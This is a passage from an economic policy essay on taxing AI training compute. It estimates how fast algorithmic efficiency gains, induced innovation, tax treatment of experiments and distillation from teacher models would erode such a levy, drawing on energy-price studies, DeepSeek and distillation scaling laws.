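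Advancing the frontier is harder than catching up, because a follower knows that the result is possible, can often learn how the leader achieved it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. It is also harder to measure. Researchers can observe catching up directly, but to measure efficiency at the frontier they have to estimate how much compute older methods would have needed to reach a capability that nobody had reached before, and they can do this only by extrapolating from smaller models.

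The catch-up figures are imprecise, even though they come from direct observation. The estimated yearly fall in required compute ranges from twofold to 30,000-fold across individual trend lines, some of which rest on two or three record-setting models. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two notoriously inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Removing both lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 but left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection.

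Other objections are stronger. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and newer models often use more compute on each answer, which the measure does not count. Even if this extra inference distorts the estimate of efficiency, it is still a way to avoid a tax on training compute. MIRI itself expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the fall would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

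### How soon progress cancels a levy

Once better methods have halved the compute that a particular model needs, training it under a 100 percent levy costs the same, tax included, as it did before the levy. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and the levy rate is t, this takes

months = 12 × ln(1 + t) / ln g

At g = 3, training the model from the illustrative $100 million run takes half as much compute after 7.6 months, so the developer pays $50 million for compute and $50 million in tax.

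| Annual gain in efficiency | Basis | Months to cancel a 100 percent levy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | Small experiments by Patel and Han | 18.4 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 7.6 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.6 |
| 10 times | Best guess in the essay from Epoch AI | 3.6 |
| 16 times | Median catch-up rate from MIRI | 3.0 |
| 60 times | Weighted catch-up rate from MIRI | 2.0 |

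The best guess of 10 has an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, so even someone who trusts it should allow for anything from about two months to a year. The catch-up rates apply to a developer copying an existing capability. The middle rows are a better guide for a developer trying to build the most capable model in the world.

After those months have passed, a developer with a fixed budget is still behind where it would have been without the levy, because methods would have improved anyway. At g = 3, the lag is 7.6 months if compute doesn't otherwise grow, and a little over three months if training compute also grows about fourfold a year, as it has for notable models. In either case, the levy delays progress once but doesn't change its later pace, unless it also affects research.

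Cheaper hardware slightly shortens the time developers need to offset the tax. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this would offset a 100 percent tax in 6.1 months. If the tax were instead fixed at the initial price per FLOP, offsetting it would take 6.8 months, because the tax would not fall with hardware prices.

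At g = 3 and constant hardware prices, algorithmic progress would offset a 1 percent levy in about three days. To keep the cost of training a given model at twice its original level, the levy would have to rise to 500 percent after one year and 1,700 percent after two.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

These calculations assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a run of any size. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence against this. They removed innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the innovations they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced compute by less than a factor of ten at that scale, whereas the 2024 estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

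The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, gives an advantage of 352 times. A better balance between parameters and training text contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360 times, which is much closer to 22,000 but still well short of it. In a run of 10^16 FLOP, however, the whole decade of progress may have been worth only about 20 times.

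The largest model in these experiments had just 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI is rightly wary of extending such results across five orders of magnitude. Still, if the basic finding holds, a levy that keeps runs small could also deprive developers of some of the benefit of better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with two formulas, in which A is the quality of algorithms, T is training compute and C is capability:

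C = A · T or C = min(A, T) · T

Under the first formula, halving T halves C, and doubling A makes up the loss. The second formula is deliberately extreme. As long as T is smaller than A, C equals T squared, so halving T cuts C to a quarter and better algorithms don't raise it. In that case, a tax could hold capability down for as long as it held compute down.

The actual loss looks much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage of recent transformers over the LSTM grows about 63 percent a year when compute grows 4.1-fold. On those figures, halving a run loses about a fifth of that advantage, and a tenfold cut loses a little over half. Even this overstates the loss to a developer today, who would not go back to an LSTM. Compared with an untaxed transformer, one trained with half the compute loses only that compute.

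The larger risk to progress is that a tax would hinder the search for new methods. If the next major architecture works only in very large runs, it may look worthless in small tests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the most important past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. AI laboratories already use most of the compute they buy for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so a tax that covered experiments would make the search more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues warn that regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

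But many improvements do work in small runs. Sanderson and colleagues trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three techniques together gave a 3.5-fold efficiency gain in the smaller model and a 1.8-fold gain in the larger. Two others made the smaller model less efficient and barely changed the efficiency of the larger, which is consistent with their needing scale. Patel and Han also measured data improvements in tiny runs, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. These savings would still be available under a levy. In the economic model described earlier, a 100 percent levy would at most halve the size of a frontier run, so it would probably not push such a run below the size at which today's methods improve efficiency.

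### Why efficient developers may buy more compute

A developer with a better method can use less compute, or use the same amount to build a better model. In the economic model where the developer chooses capability freely, training compute is T = aV / (1 + t), however efficient its methods are. Doubling efficiency therefore adds 0.69a to capability and leaves both T and the tax revenue unchanged. That is good for a levy meant to raise revenue, but a corrective levy would collect the same amount while the models became more capable.

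When a resource is used more efficiently, total use of it can even rise, an extreme case of the rebound effect known as the Jevons paradox. In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's inexpensive models led many people to predict lower demand for chips, an essay published by Epoch AI argued that the paradox would apply to AI. This requires the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods to exceed 1, so that buyers readily replace other things, such as human labor, with AI as it gets cheaper.

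Suppose AI is a small part of the economy, its price depends only on compute, and the compute needed for each AI service halves. With an elasticity of σ, spending on AI and total compute both change by a factor of about 2^(σ − 1). At σ = 2, people buy four times as many services, so total compute doubles. At σ = 1 it stays the same, and at σ = 0.5 it falls by 29 percent.

The same willingness to substitute would make a tax on all AI compute more powerful. At σ = 2, doubling the price of compute would cut its use to a quarter. If efficiency then doubled, use would recover to half its original level. Without the tax, the same efficiency gain would have raised use to twice its original level.

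The essay's evidence for a strong rebound is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were rapidly becoming more efficient. This shows that greater efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but not that efficiency caused the rise, since investors might have spent more anyway as AI products improved.

Greater efficiency has had mixed effects on the use of other resources. Most studies of energy find that the rebound cancels only part of the saving, and better fuel economy in cars has mostly reduced fuel use. But more efficient use of water has often increased total consumption. As the price of computing collapsed, its share of American economic output grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000, and then declined. The essay suggests that markets became saturated, because a second phone adds little for someone who already has one.

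AI would be an exception to this pattern if it could do most kinds of human work. Wages make up about 60 percent of US output, and spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6 percent when the essay appeared, so that spending would have room to grow a hundredfold. If AI remained closer to a good chatbot, demand would eventually level off and better methods would reduce spending on compute.

The argument is about all AI compute, but a tax on training covers only part of it. Methods that improve the largest models encourage bigger training runs, which would be taxed. If a method mainly makes existing capabilities cheaper, it brings in more users, and most of the extra compute goes to untaxed inference.

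## Whether dearer compute speeds up better algorithms

Better algorithms lower a developer's tax bill whether or not the tax prompted them. If methods would have improved at the same pace anyway, a legislature can treat the improvement like falling hardware prices and raise the rate to keep up. But if the tax makes developers look harder for ways to save compute, it erodes faster, and raising the rate speeds up the erosion. There is no tax on training compute to study, so the evidence has to come from economic theory, energy prices and restrictions on chip exports.

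### Induced innovation

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks proposed that a rise in the price of an input encourages invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". Economists call this induced innovation. It differs from substitution, in which a developer changes its mix of inputs using methods it already knows. An induced innovation is a new method, and developers keep it even if the legislature later repeals the tax.

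In the model of directed technical change developed by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, scarcity of an input attracts research on saving it only when firms cannot easily replace it with something else. A higher price encourages inventors by making each saved unit more valuable, but it also discourages them because firms use less of the input, leaving fewer units to save.

Both effects appear in the economic model used earlier, in which a developer spends $100 million each on training and inference before a 100 percent levy. Suppose a researcher finds a method that halves the training compute needed for any given result. If the developer must keep capability fixed, the method cuts its total cost from $200 million to $141 million without the levy, and from $283 million to $200 million with it. The saving rises from $59 million to $83 million, so the levy makes the method 41 percent more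 valuable. If the developer can choose its capability freely, the method is worth $69 million with or without the levy, because the levy doubles the value of each FLOP saved but halves the number of FLOPs the developer buys. A levy therefore gives a developer racing its rivals more reason to look for better methods, but may give one under less pressure no extra reason.

### What happened when energy prices rose

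Newell, Jaffe and Stavins ran the most detailed test of Hicks's idea in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999). They collected data on 1,425 models of air conditioners and gas water heaters, mostly from Sears mail-order catalogs published between 1958 and 1993. For each product, they estimated how much more it cost to make a model that used less energy, and how this trade-off changed over time.

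Energy prices had no clear effect on the overall pace of innovation, meaning how fast products became cheaper to make and run at the same time. They affected the direction of innovation for air conditioners, where saving energy became cheaper relative to other improvements, but not for water heaters. They also affected which models Sears offered among those manufacturers already knew how to make. Newell and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level. The relative price of electricity actually rose 24 percent by 1993, and that of gas rose 69 percent.

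| Product | Gain in energy efficiency, 1973–1993 | Part due to energy prices | Part due to efficiency standards | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 29.7 percent | 8.2 points | 7.1 points | 12.7 points |
| Central air conditioners (to 1988) | 58.9 percent | 16.1 points | no standards yet | 36.8 points |
| Gas water heaters | 11.2 percent | 5.1 points | 7.6 points | −1.1 points |

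The parts don't add up exactly because the model is nonlinear, and the estimated price effect for room air conditioners is too imprecise to rule out zero. Still, higher prices seem to explain between a quarter and a half of the gains. Most of the improvement in central air conditioners would have happened without them.

Patents measure invention more directly. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that both higher energy prices and a better stock of existing knowledge led to more energy-related inventions. In a working version of the study, Popp (1999) sorted the patents into 22 technology groups, such as solar energy and the reuse of industrial waste heat. He measured each group as a share of all American patent applications, so that general changes in patenting would not distort the result. Patenting in most groups jumped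 during the energy crises of the 1970s and peaked late in that decade, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes the early peak to diminishing returns to research, because inventors had already found the easier improvements.

Ley, Stucki and Woerter later studied industries in 18 rich countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10 percent higher, firms produced 3.4 percent more green innovations. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2016) found a similar shift among carmakers in patents from 80 countries. Firms facing higher fuel prices, including taxes, patented more in electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and less in combustion engines. They also tended to continue with the technology they had worked on before.

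Not every study agrees. *Lessons From Patents*, Popp's (2003) review of this research, describes work by Jaffe and Palmer on American industries that spent different amounts on controlling pollution. A 10 percent rise in that spending was associated with only a 1.5 percent rise in spending on related research and no detectable change in patents. *Fueling the innovative process*, a paper on oil prices and car patents, notes that higher costs can also push firms to cut their research budgets.

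If algorithmic progress responded to compute prices as strongly as green innovation responded to energy prices in the study by Ley and colleagues, a 100 percent levy would increase the rate of innovation by about 27 percent. If the compute needed for a given model was falling threefold a year before the levy, it would fall about fourfold a year with it, and developers would offset the levy's cost in 6.0 months instead of 7.6. A 1 percent levy would increase innovation by about 0.3 percent, which is too little to detect.

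This calculation is crude. It counts patents rather than measuring how much they save, and a doubling of price is far outside the range where the 3.4 percent figure is reliable. Ley and colleagues, who used five-year average prices, also found that the response grew with the delay between prices and innovation. Ordinary algorithmic progress would cancel out a levy long before a response that slow arrived. AI researchers can test an idea in days, so they would probably respond faster, but we can't infer how much faster from the energy studies.

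A levy that lasted for decades might have larger effects. Popp (1998) simulated a 10 percent energy tax on 13 energy-intensive industries. At first, most of the energy savings came from substitution, but in the long run new inventions saved much more, because each one adds to the knowledge that later inventors use.

### Chip controls and DeepSeek

The closest thing to a test of this in AI began in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the US tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. Chinese developers had to pay more for advanced chips or do without them, while American developers could still buy the best ones.

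Bornstein and Bedi argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) that this scarcity gave Chinese developers a strong incentive to save compute. Their example is DeepSeek, which used a mixture of experts and compressed the data that attention keeps in memory. They say that DeepSeek matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost, and conclude that much milder incentives could lead other companies to become more efficient.

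Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips and performed no better. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was never money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips", which fits the explanation that scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient. However, some people doubt DeepSeek's training figures, and there are at least three other explanations for its efficiency.

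Methods were improving everywhere. A threefold annual gain would account for a factor of only 1.6 in five months, well short of the elevenfold difference in chip-hours, but Llama 3.1 405B was a dense model with a reputation for inefficiency, so any competitor would look efficient beside it. Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in January 2025, that DeepSeek-V3 was roughly where the existing trend of falling costs would have put it. He runs a competitor and supports the controls, so he is not neutral. Researchers at Google had also applied the mixture of experts to language models by 2017, five years before the controls, so scarcity may have encouraged DeepSeek to refine the idea but didn't produce it. Bornstein and Bedi mention that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold. Emissions also depend on where the electricity comes from, but the example shows that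 a company with plenty of compute will still work hard on efficiency.

Another explanation is that DeepSeek learned from its competitors by reading their published research and, as Anthropic has alleged, by training on their models' outputs.

A third is that compute was less scarce than the rules suggest. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek reportedly bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls began. DeepSeek-V3 and its successor R1 used the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) presents evidence that major Chinese companies were still obtaining restricted chips two years after the controls began. It also describes Chinese laboratories that used better training software to build leading models on permitted chips.

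The controls may well have influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on. But nobody can observe a DeepSeek with unlimited chips, and its efficiency has many other possible explanations, so it is hard to say how much of it came from scarcity.

Even a clear answer about DeepSeek would be a poor guide to the effects of a tax. The H800 performs ordinary training calculations about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek therefore had a reason to reduce communication between chips, and its engineers limited how many servers each token could be sent to. That work would save little under a tax per FLOP, which depends on the number of calculations, whichever chip does them. A tax also adds a known cost. A developer facing a 100 percent tax can always buy another FLOP for twice the usual price, while a developer facing a ban may be unable to get a chip at any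 price and must worry that the rules will tighten. If scarcity did make DeepSeek more inventive, a moderate tax would probably have a weaker effect.

### Whether laboratories with less compute invent more

If scarcity reliably produced better methods, laboratories with little compute should lead the field in inventing them. Epoch AI examined this in a 2026 essay on whether such laboratories can keep up. In 2025, for example, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic.

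Laboratories that spend less on compute may invent more. A laboratory that can't afford a huge training run has to make better use of a small one. It may also take more risks, since a failed experiment with a new method costs it less than it would cost a laboratory training a model many times larger. DeepSeek's compressed attention and its reinforcement learning method, GRPO, are well-known examples of such inventions.

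Epoch AI thinks richer laboratories probably find better algorithms faster. They can run more experiments, test whether an idea still works in a large model, and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google, which had plenty of compute. Poorer laboratories can't close the gap by copying, because richer ones can copy them just as easily, especially when the poorer ones publish their methods.

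This comparison may understate the effect of scarcity, because the laboratories with more compute also have more money and staff. A levy that applied to everyone would not make one laboratory poor relative to another. But the comparison is still evidence against the idea that a shortage of compute is enough to produce better algorithms.

### How much compute an invention takes

Sanderson and colleagues call an innovation compute-dependent if it gives most of its benefit in large models, and compute-independent if it helps at any size. The table gives separate results for four of the techniques they tried in their two small models. A figure above 1 means the technique saved compute, and a figure below 1 means it wasted compute.

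| Technique | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode the order of words | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which skips some pairs of words | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A laboratory that tested ideas only on the smaller model would have rejected sparse attention. The technique nearly broke even in the model twice that size, and Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it cuts compute by a factor of 5 to 7 in suitable large models. They also classify the transformer and the mixture of experts as compute-dependent, and these bring the largest savings on their list. Both models in the experiment were far too small to confirm those savings, and each training run stopped after 50,000 of the about 600,000 steps in a full run.

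An innovation that works best in large models may still be cheap to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. At the illustrative price of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, that is $40 of compute, and a 100 percent levy would add $40. FlashAttention took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly $600. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of FLOP, usually because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time, but a levy per FLOP would add little to their cost.

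Barnett also found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations with no more than eight H100 chips and no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in China. A tax restricts researchers less than a cap does, because they can pay it and continue their work.

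These figures leave out a great deal, as Barnett acknowledges. They cover published successes, so they omit failed experiments, most of the later work of checking that a method works in large models, and whatever closed laboratories developed in secret. Counting innovations also treats a minor adjustment as equal to the transformer, although the transformer falls well under both limits.

The cost of research is also rising. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, compute use grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). If that continues, the median such innovation will use 10^24 FLOP in 2028. At the illustrative price, this would be $1 million of compute for one successful idea. A levy that doubled the price would start to matter to a university, though hardly to a frontier company.

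### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A tax on experiments would slow research less if laboratories could make up for fewer experiments with more or better thinking. Both elasticity estimates mentioned earlier, 2.58 and about zero, come from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The paper compares the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

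Over those years compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and laboratories used far more of it per researcher. If only the total number of FLOPs matters, this suggests that laboratories can easily substitute compute for researchers, which gives the high estimate. But frontier models also became much larger. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of a frontier run, its price rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. Laboratories kept buying these experiments despite the rising price, which suggests that they could not do without them and gives the estimate near zero.

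Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory always used one-third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio they took from a press report on OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. The high estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. A value of 0.89 would make compute and researchers slight complements instead of substitutes.

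The one-third ratio also conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that AI laboratories use most of the compute they buy for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI likewise spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. The sources may disagree partly because they count different things as research, but the conflict makes the assumption behind both estimates look doubtful.

### Taxing or exempting experiments

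If most of the compute used to build models goes to experiments, a tax on final training runs alone would miss most of it. Whether the tax covers experiments would also affect how fast methods improve.

Suppose a laboratory spends half its research budget on compute and half on staff, and a 100 percent levy on compute covers experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff is 2.58, the laboratory shifts toward staff, and the same amount of research costs 29 percent more. If instead experiments must resemble frontier runs and nothing can replace them, the levy also makes frontier runs smaller, so the experiments can shrink too. Research then costs 21 percent more if capability is fixed. If the laboratory chooses its capability freely, the frontier run halves in size while the price of compute doubles, so an experiment costs the same as before.

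The value of a better method rises 41 percent when capability is fixed and stays the same when the developer chooses capability freely. The table combines these changes in value with the costs above to show how the reward for each dollar spent on compute-saving research changes.

| Developer | Experiments taxed | Experiments exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability fixed | 9 to 17 percent higher | 41 to 66 percent higher |
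| Capability chosen freely | between 23 percent lower and unchanged | between unchanged and 33 percent higher |

The ranges reflect the two estimates of how easily researchers can replace experiments. The figures describe incentives in a simple model, and the pace of discovery would probably change by less, since good ideas get harder to find. But on these assumptions, whether the tax covers experiments matters more than which estimate is right. If experiments are exempt, the tax gives laboratories an incentive to look for ways around it, but taxing experiments too removes most of that incentive and could slow the search at developers under less competitive pressure.

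This is a reason to tax experiments if the levy is meant to reduce danger, though the tax would also fall on safety experiments. Taxing experiments would give a levy meant to raise revenue a much larger base. Exempting small experiments would cost little revenue and spare universities, and by Barnett's figures it would leave many useful discoveries untaxed. Exempting all experiments would give developers a reason to describe large training runs as research.

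Taxing experiments also makes it more attractive to use AI systems for some of the work of researchers, because that work is inference, which a tax on training compute doesn't cover. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that such systems may soon be held back by a shortage of human help with the parts of research they can't do, or of compute for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, adding more AI researchers would achieve little, and a tax on experiments would be hard to avoid. But developers could replace taxed experiments with untaxed inference if AI researchers can choose experiments well enough to need fewer of them.

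## Small models taught by large ones

A developer can also save training compute by using a model that has already been trained. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper versions for customers, and some allegedly distill their competitors' models. The effect on a compute tax depends mostly on who trained the teacher and whether anyone paid tax on that training.

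### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary training, a model learns to give a high probability to the token that comes next. In distillation, the student instead learns to match all the probabilities that the teacher gives for that position.

The teacher computes a score z for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(a) = e^(z_a / τ) / Σ_b e^(z_b / τ)

Here, a is one token, the sum runs over all tokens b, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the passage so far is "She poured herself a cup of", and the teacher gives scores of 4 to "coffee", 2 to "tea" and 0 to "soup". If we ignore all other tokens, the probabilities at τ = 1 are about 87, 12 and 2 percent. At τ = 2 they are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. A higher temperature makes the differences between the less likely tokens easier for the student to learn.

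The student's loss on each token is

loss = −τ² Σ_a p_teacher(a) · ln p_student(a)

This loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. At τ = 1, a student that gave the three words 60, 30 and 10 percent would have a loss of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for a perfect match. The factor τ² keeps the adjustments to the student about the same size at any temperature. Developers can also mix this loss with the ordinary one, so the student learns from the real next token too.

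In a simpler variant, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it in the ordinary way. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so it works even if the developer can reach the teacher only through a paid service.

Researchers have several explanations for why a student learns more per FLOP from a teacher than from raw text. A raw passage shows only one continuation, so a model has to read many similar passages to learn that tea is a more likely drink than soup. The teacher's probabilities provide that information all at once. They also average out the chance choices of any one writer. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, list these explanations among others and say that researchers have not agreed on one. Neither explains why training on the teacher's written text works. That benefit probably comes from better material, such as solutions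 that spell out every step.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues, who worked at Apple and Oxford, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They used the teacher's probabilities at τ = 1, which produced the best students, and fitted this formula to the results:

L_S = L_T + (1 / L_T^c0) · (1 + (L_T / (d · L_0))^(1/f))^(−c1·f) · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

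L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, and L_0 is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training. N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula predicted losses to within about 1 percent.

The last bracket resembles the ordinary scaling law, so a larger student trained on more text imitates its teacher better. The teacher's size and training text affect the student only through L_T. A small teacher trained for a long time is therefore as useful as a large one with the same loss.

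A better teacher does not always produce a better student. As L_T falls, the first term falls too, but the terms that multiply the last bracket grow, because a more capable teacher is harder for the student to imitate. Past some point the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and because of it a developer can't simply pair the best available teacher with a tiny student.

Busbridge and colleagues then compared distillation with ordinary training for models of the same size. Distillation does better when text or compute is limited. With enough of either, ordinary training catches up, because it eventually reaches the best performance possible for a model of that size, while a distilled student is usually limited by its teacher's flaws. Larger students benefit from distillation up to a higher compute budget.

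That comparison treats the teacher as free. The full cost of distillation, in FLOP, is approximately

6 · N_S · D_S + 2 · N_T · D_S + 6 · N_T · D_T

where the subscripts S and T refer to the student and the teacher. The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's work in computing probabilities for the student's text, and the third is the teacher's own training. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the teacher's training, distillation never produced a better student than ordinary training with the same total compute. They point out that this should not be surprising, since otherwise a detour through a second model would beat training the first one directly.

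Distillation therefore saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching more students. A large AI company usually meets this condition, because it trains a flagship model anyway and can distill smaller ones from it.

The experiments were far smaller than commercial training runs, and the web text was poorly suited to testing reasoning. Busbridge and colleagues also did not test the variant with teacher-written text, though they expect their broader findings to apply to it. In earlier work, distillation during pre-training improved Google's Gemma models and Apple's own, but a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues found that it made models worse.

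### How much DeepSeek's students kept

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of steps before answering. It also released student models made by training Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5 models on text written by R1. Epoch AI compared their scores on AIME and MATH, which test competition mathematics, and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The last column below adds an estimate of the levy on each model's pre-training at 100 percent and $1 per 10^18 FLOP.

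| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | $4.0 million |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | $3.5 million |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | $1.5 million |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | $0.8 million |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | $0.2 million |

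The teacher's levy is based on Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute, 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The students' levies are calculated as if Alibaba trained every Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion tokens, the most it has reported for that family.

The largest student would owe almost as much tax as its teacher, R1. R1 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its parameters on each token, so the student, a dense model with 32 billion parameters, takes nearly as many operations to train. The 7B student would owe about 80 percent less than R1 but scores 22 points lower on GPQA. The smallest student scores only slightly better on GPQA than random guessing among four answers.

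The distillation itself costs almost nothing. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough. Training the 32B student on them takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs $800 in compute and another $800 in tax. A developer that starts from someone else's finished model, as DeepSeek did, might owe only the $800 in tax.

Epoch AI calculates that models without a teacher would have needed several times more pre-training compute to match the students' GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times more to match their MATH scores. Part of this advantage comes from inference, since the students also learned to write long chains of steps. The large difference between the two tests suggests that distillation transfers some skills much more efficiently than others.

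The evidence that distillation saves compute across many skills is weaker. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with one-sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, judging by its speed, and people comparing the two models' answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time. But mini models do considerably worse on other tests, especially when a question requires recalling many facts.

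From this evidence, Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. It thought a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher was unlikely to keep the same range of abilities. Student models may also be tuned to popular benchmarks, and learning to reason in many different settings still seems to require large-scale trial and error. Later results are hard to compare because OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its mini models and few companies admit to distilling a competitor's models.

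### The tenfold rule of thumb

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes that whenever a developer reuses an existing model, regulators assume this reduces the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. The figure comes from a mixed group of older studies.

| Work | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| DistilBERT, a student of Google's language model BERT | 40% smaller than its teacher |
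| MiniLLM | Same performance with 60% less compute |
| TinyBERT, also a student of BERT | 7.5 times smaller |
| Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | About 10 times less compute than ChatGPT |
| MiniMA, a student of Llama 2 7B | 50 times less compute |
| Kickstarting | Same performance in 9.6 times fewer training steps |
| Reincarnation | 10 to 15 times less compute to match an earlier model, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it |

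Kickstarting and reincarnation are training methods from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In kickstarting, trained programs demonstrate a task to a new one, which can eventually surpass them. Reincarnation reuses earlier programs to train a new one quickly.

Some of these figures describe the student's size and others its compute. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that a model a tenth the size needs a tenth of the compute, which holds only if both are trained on the same amount of text. A small student is also not necessarily as capable as its teacher. In the MiniLLM comparison, which holds performance fixed, the saving is only 2.5-fold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure compute savings. A tenfold saving is therefore a reasonable upper figure for a cautious regulator, but too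 high as an estimate of what a typical developer will save across all of a model's abilities.

### The levy on a teacher and its students

Suppose the rule of thumb holds exactly. Training a model from scratch with 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, a price that Pistillo and Villalobos also use, so its developer owes $100 million under a 100 percent levy. Training an equally capable student takes 10^25 FLOP, so its developer owes $10 million.

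If the developer trained a new teacher with 10^26 FLOP for that one student, it owes $110 million in total and would have done better to release the teacher. If it trains ten students from the same teacher, perhaps for different languages or professions, each student's share of the teacher's levy is $10 million, so each effectively owes $20 million. In general, with n students,

levy per student = $10 million + $100 million / n

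| Case | Levy per model | Total levy for ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Each model trained from scratch | $100 million | $1 billion |
| One new teacher for each student | $110 million | $1.1 billion |
| One new teacher for ten students | $20 million | $200 million |
| Teacher untaxed | $10 million | $100 million |

The developer saves tax once a teacher has two students, which would owe $60 million each. If one teacher taught all ten models, the inspectorate imagined earlier would receive $200 million of the $1 billion a year it needed from ten large runs.

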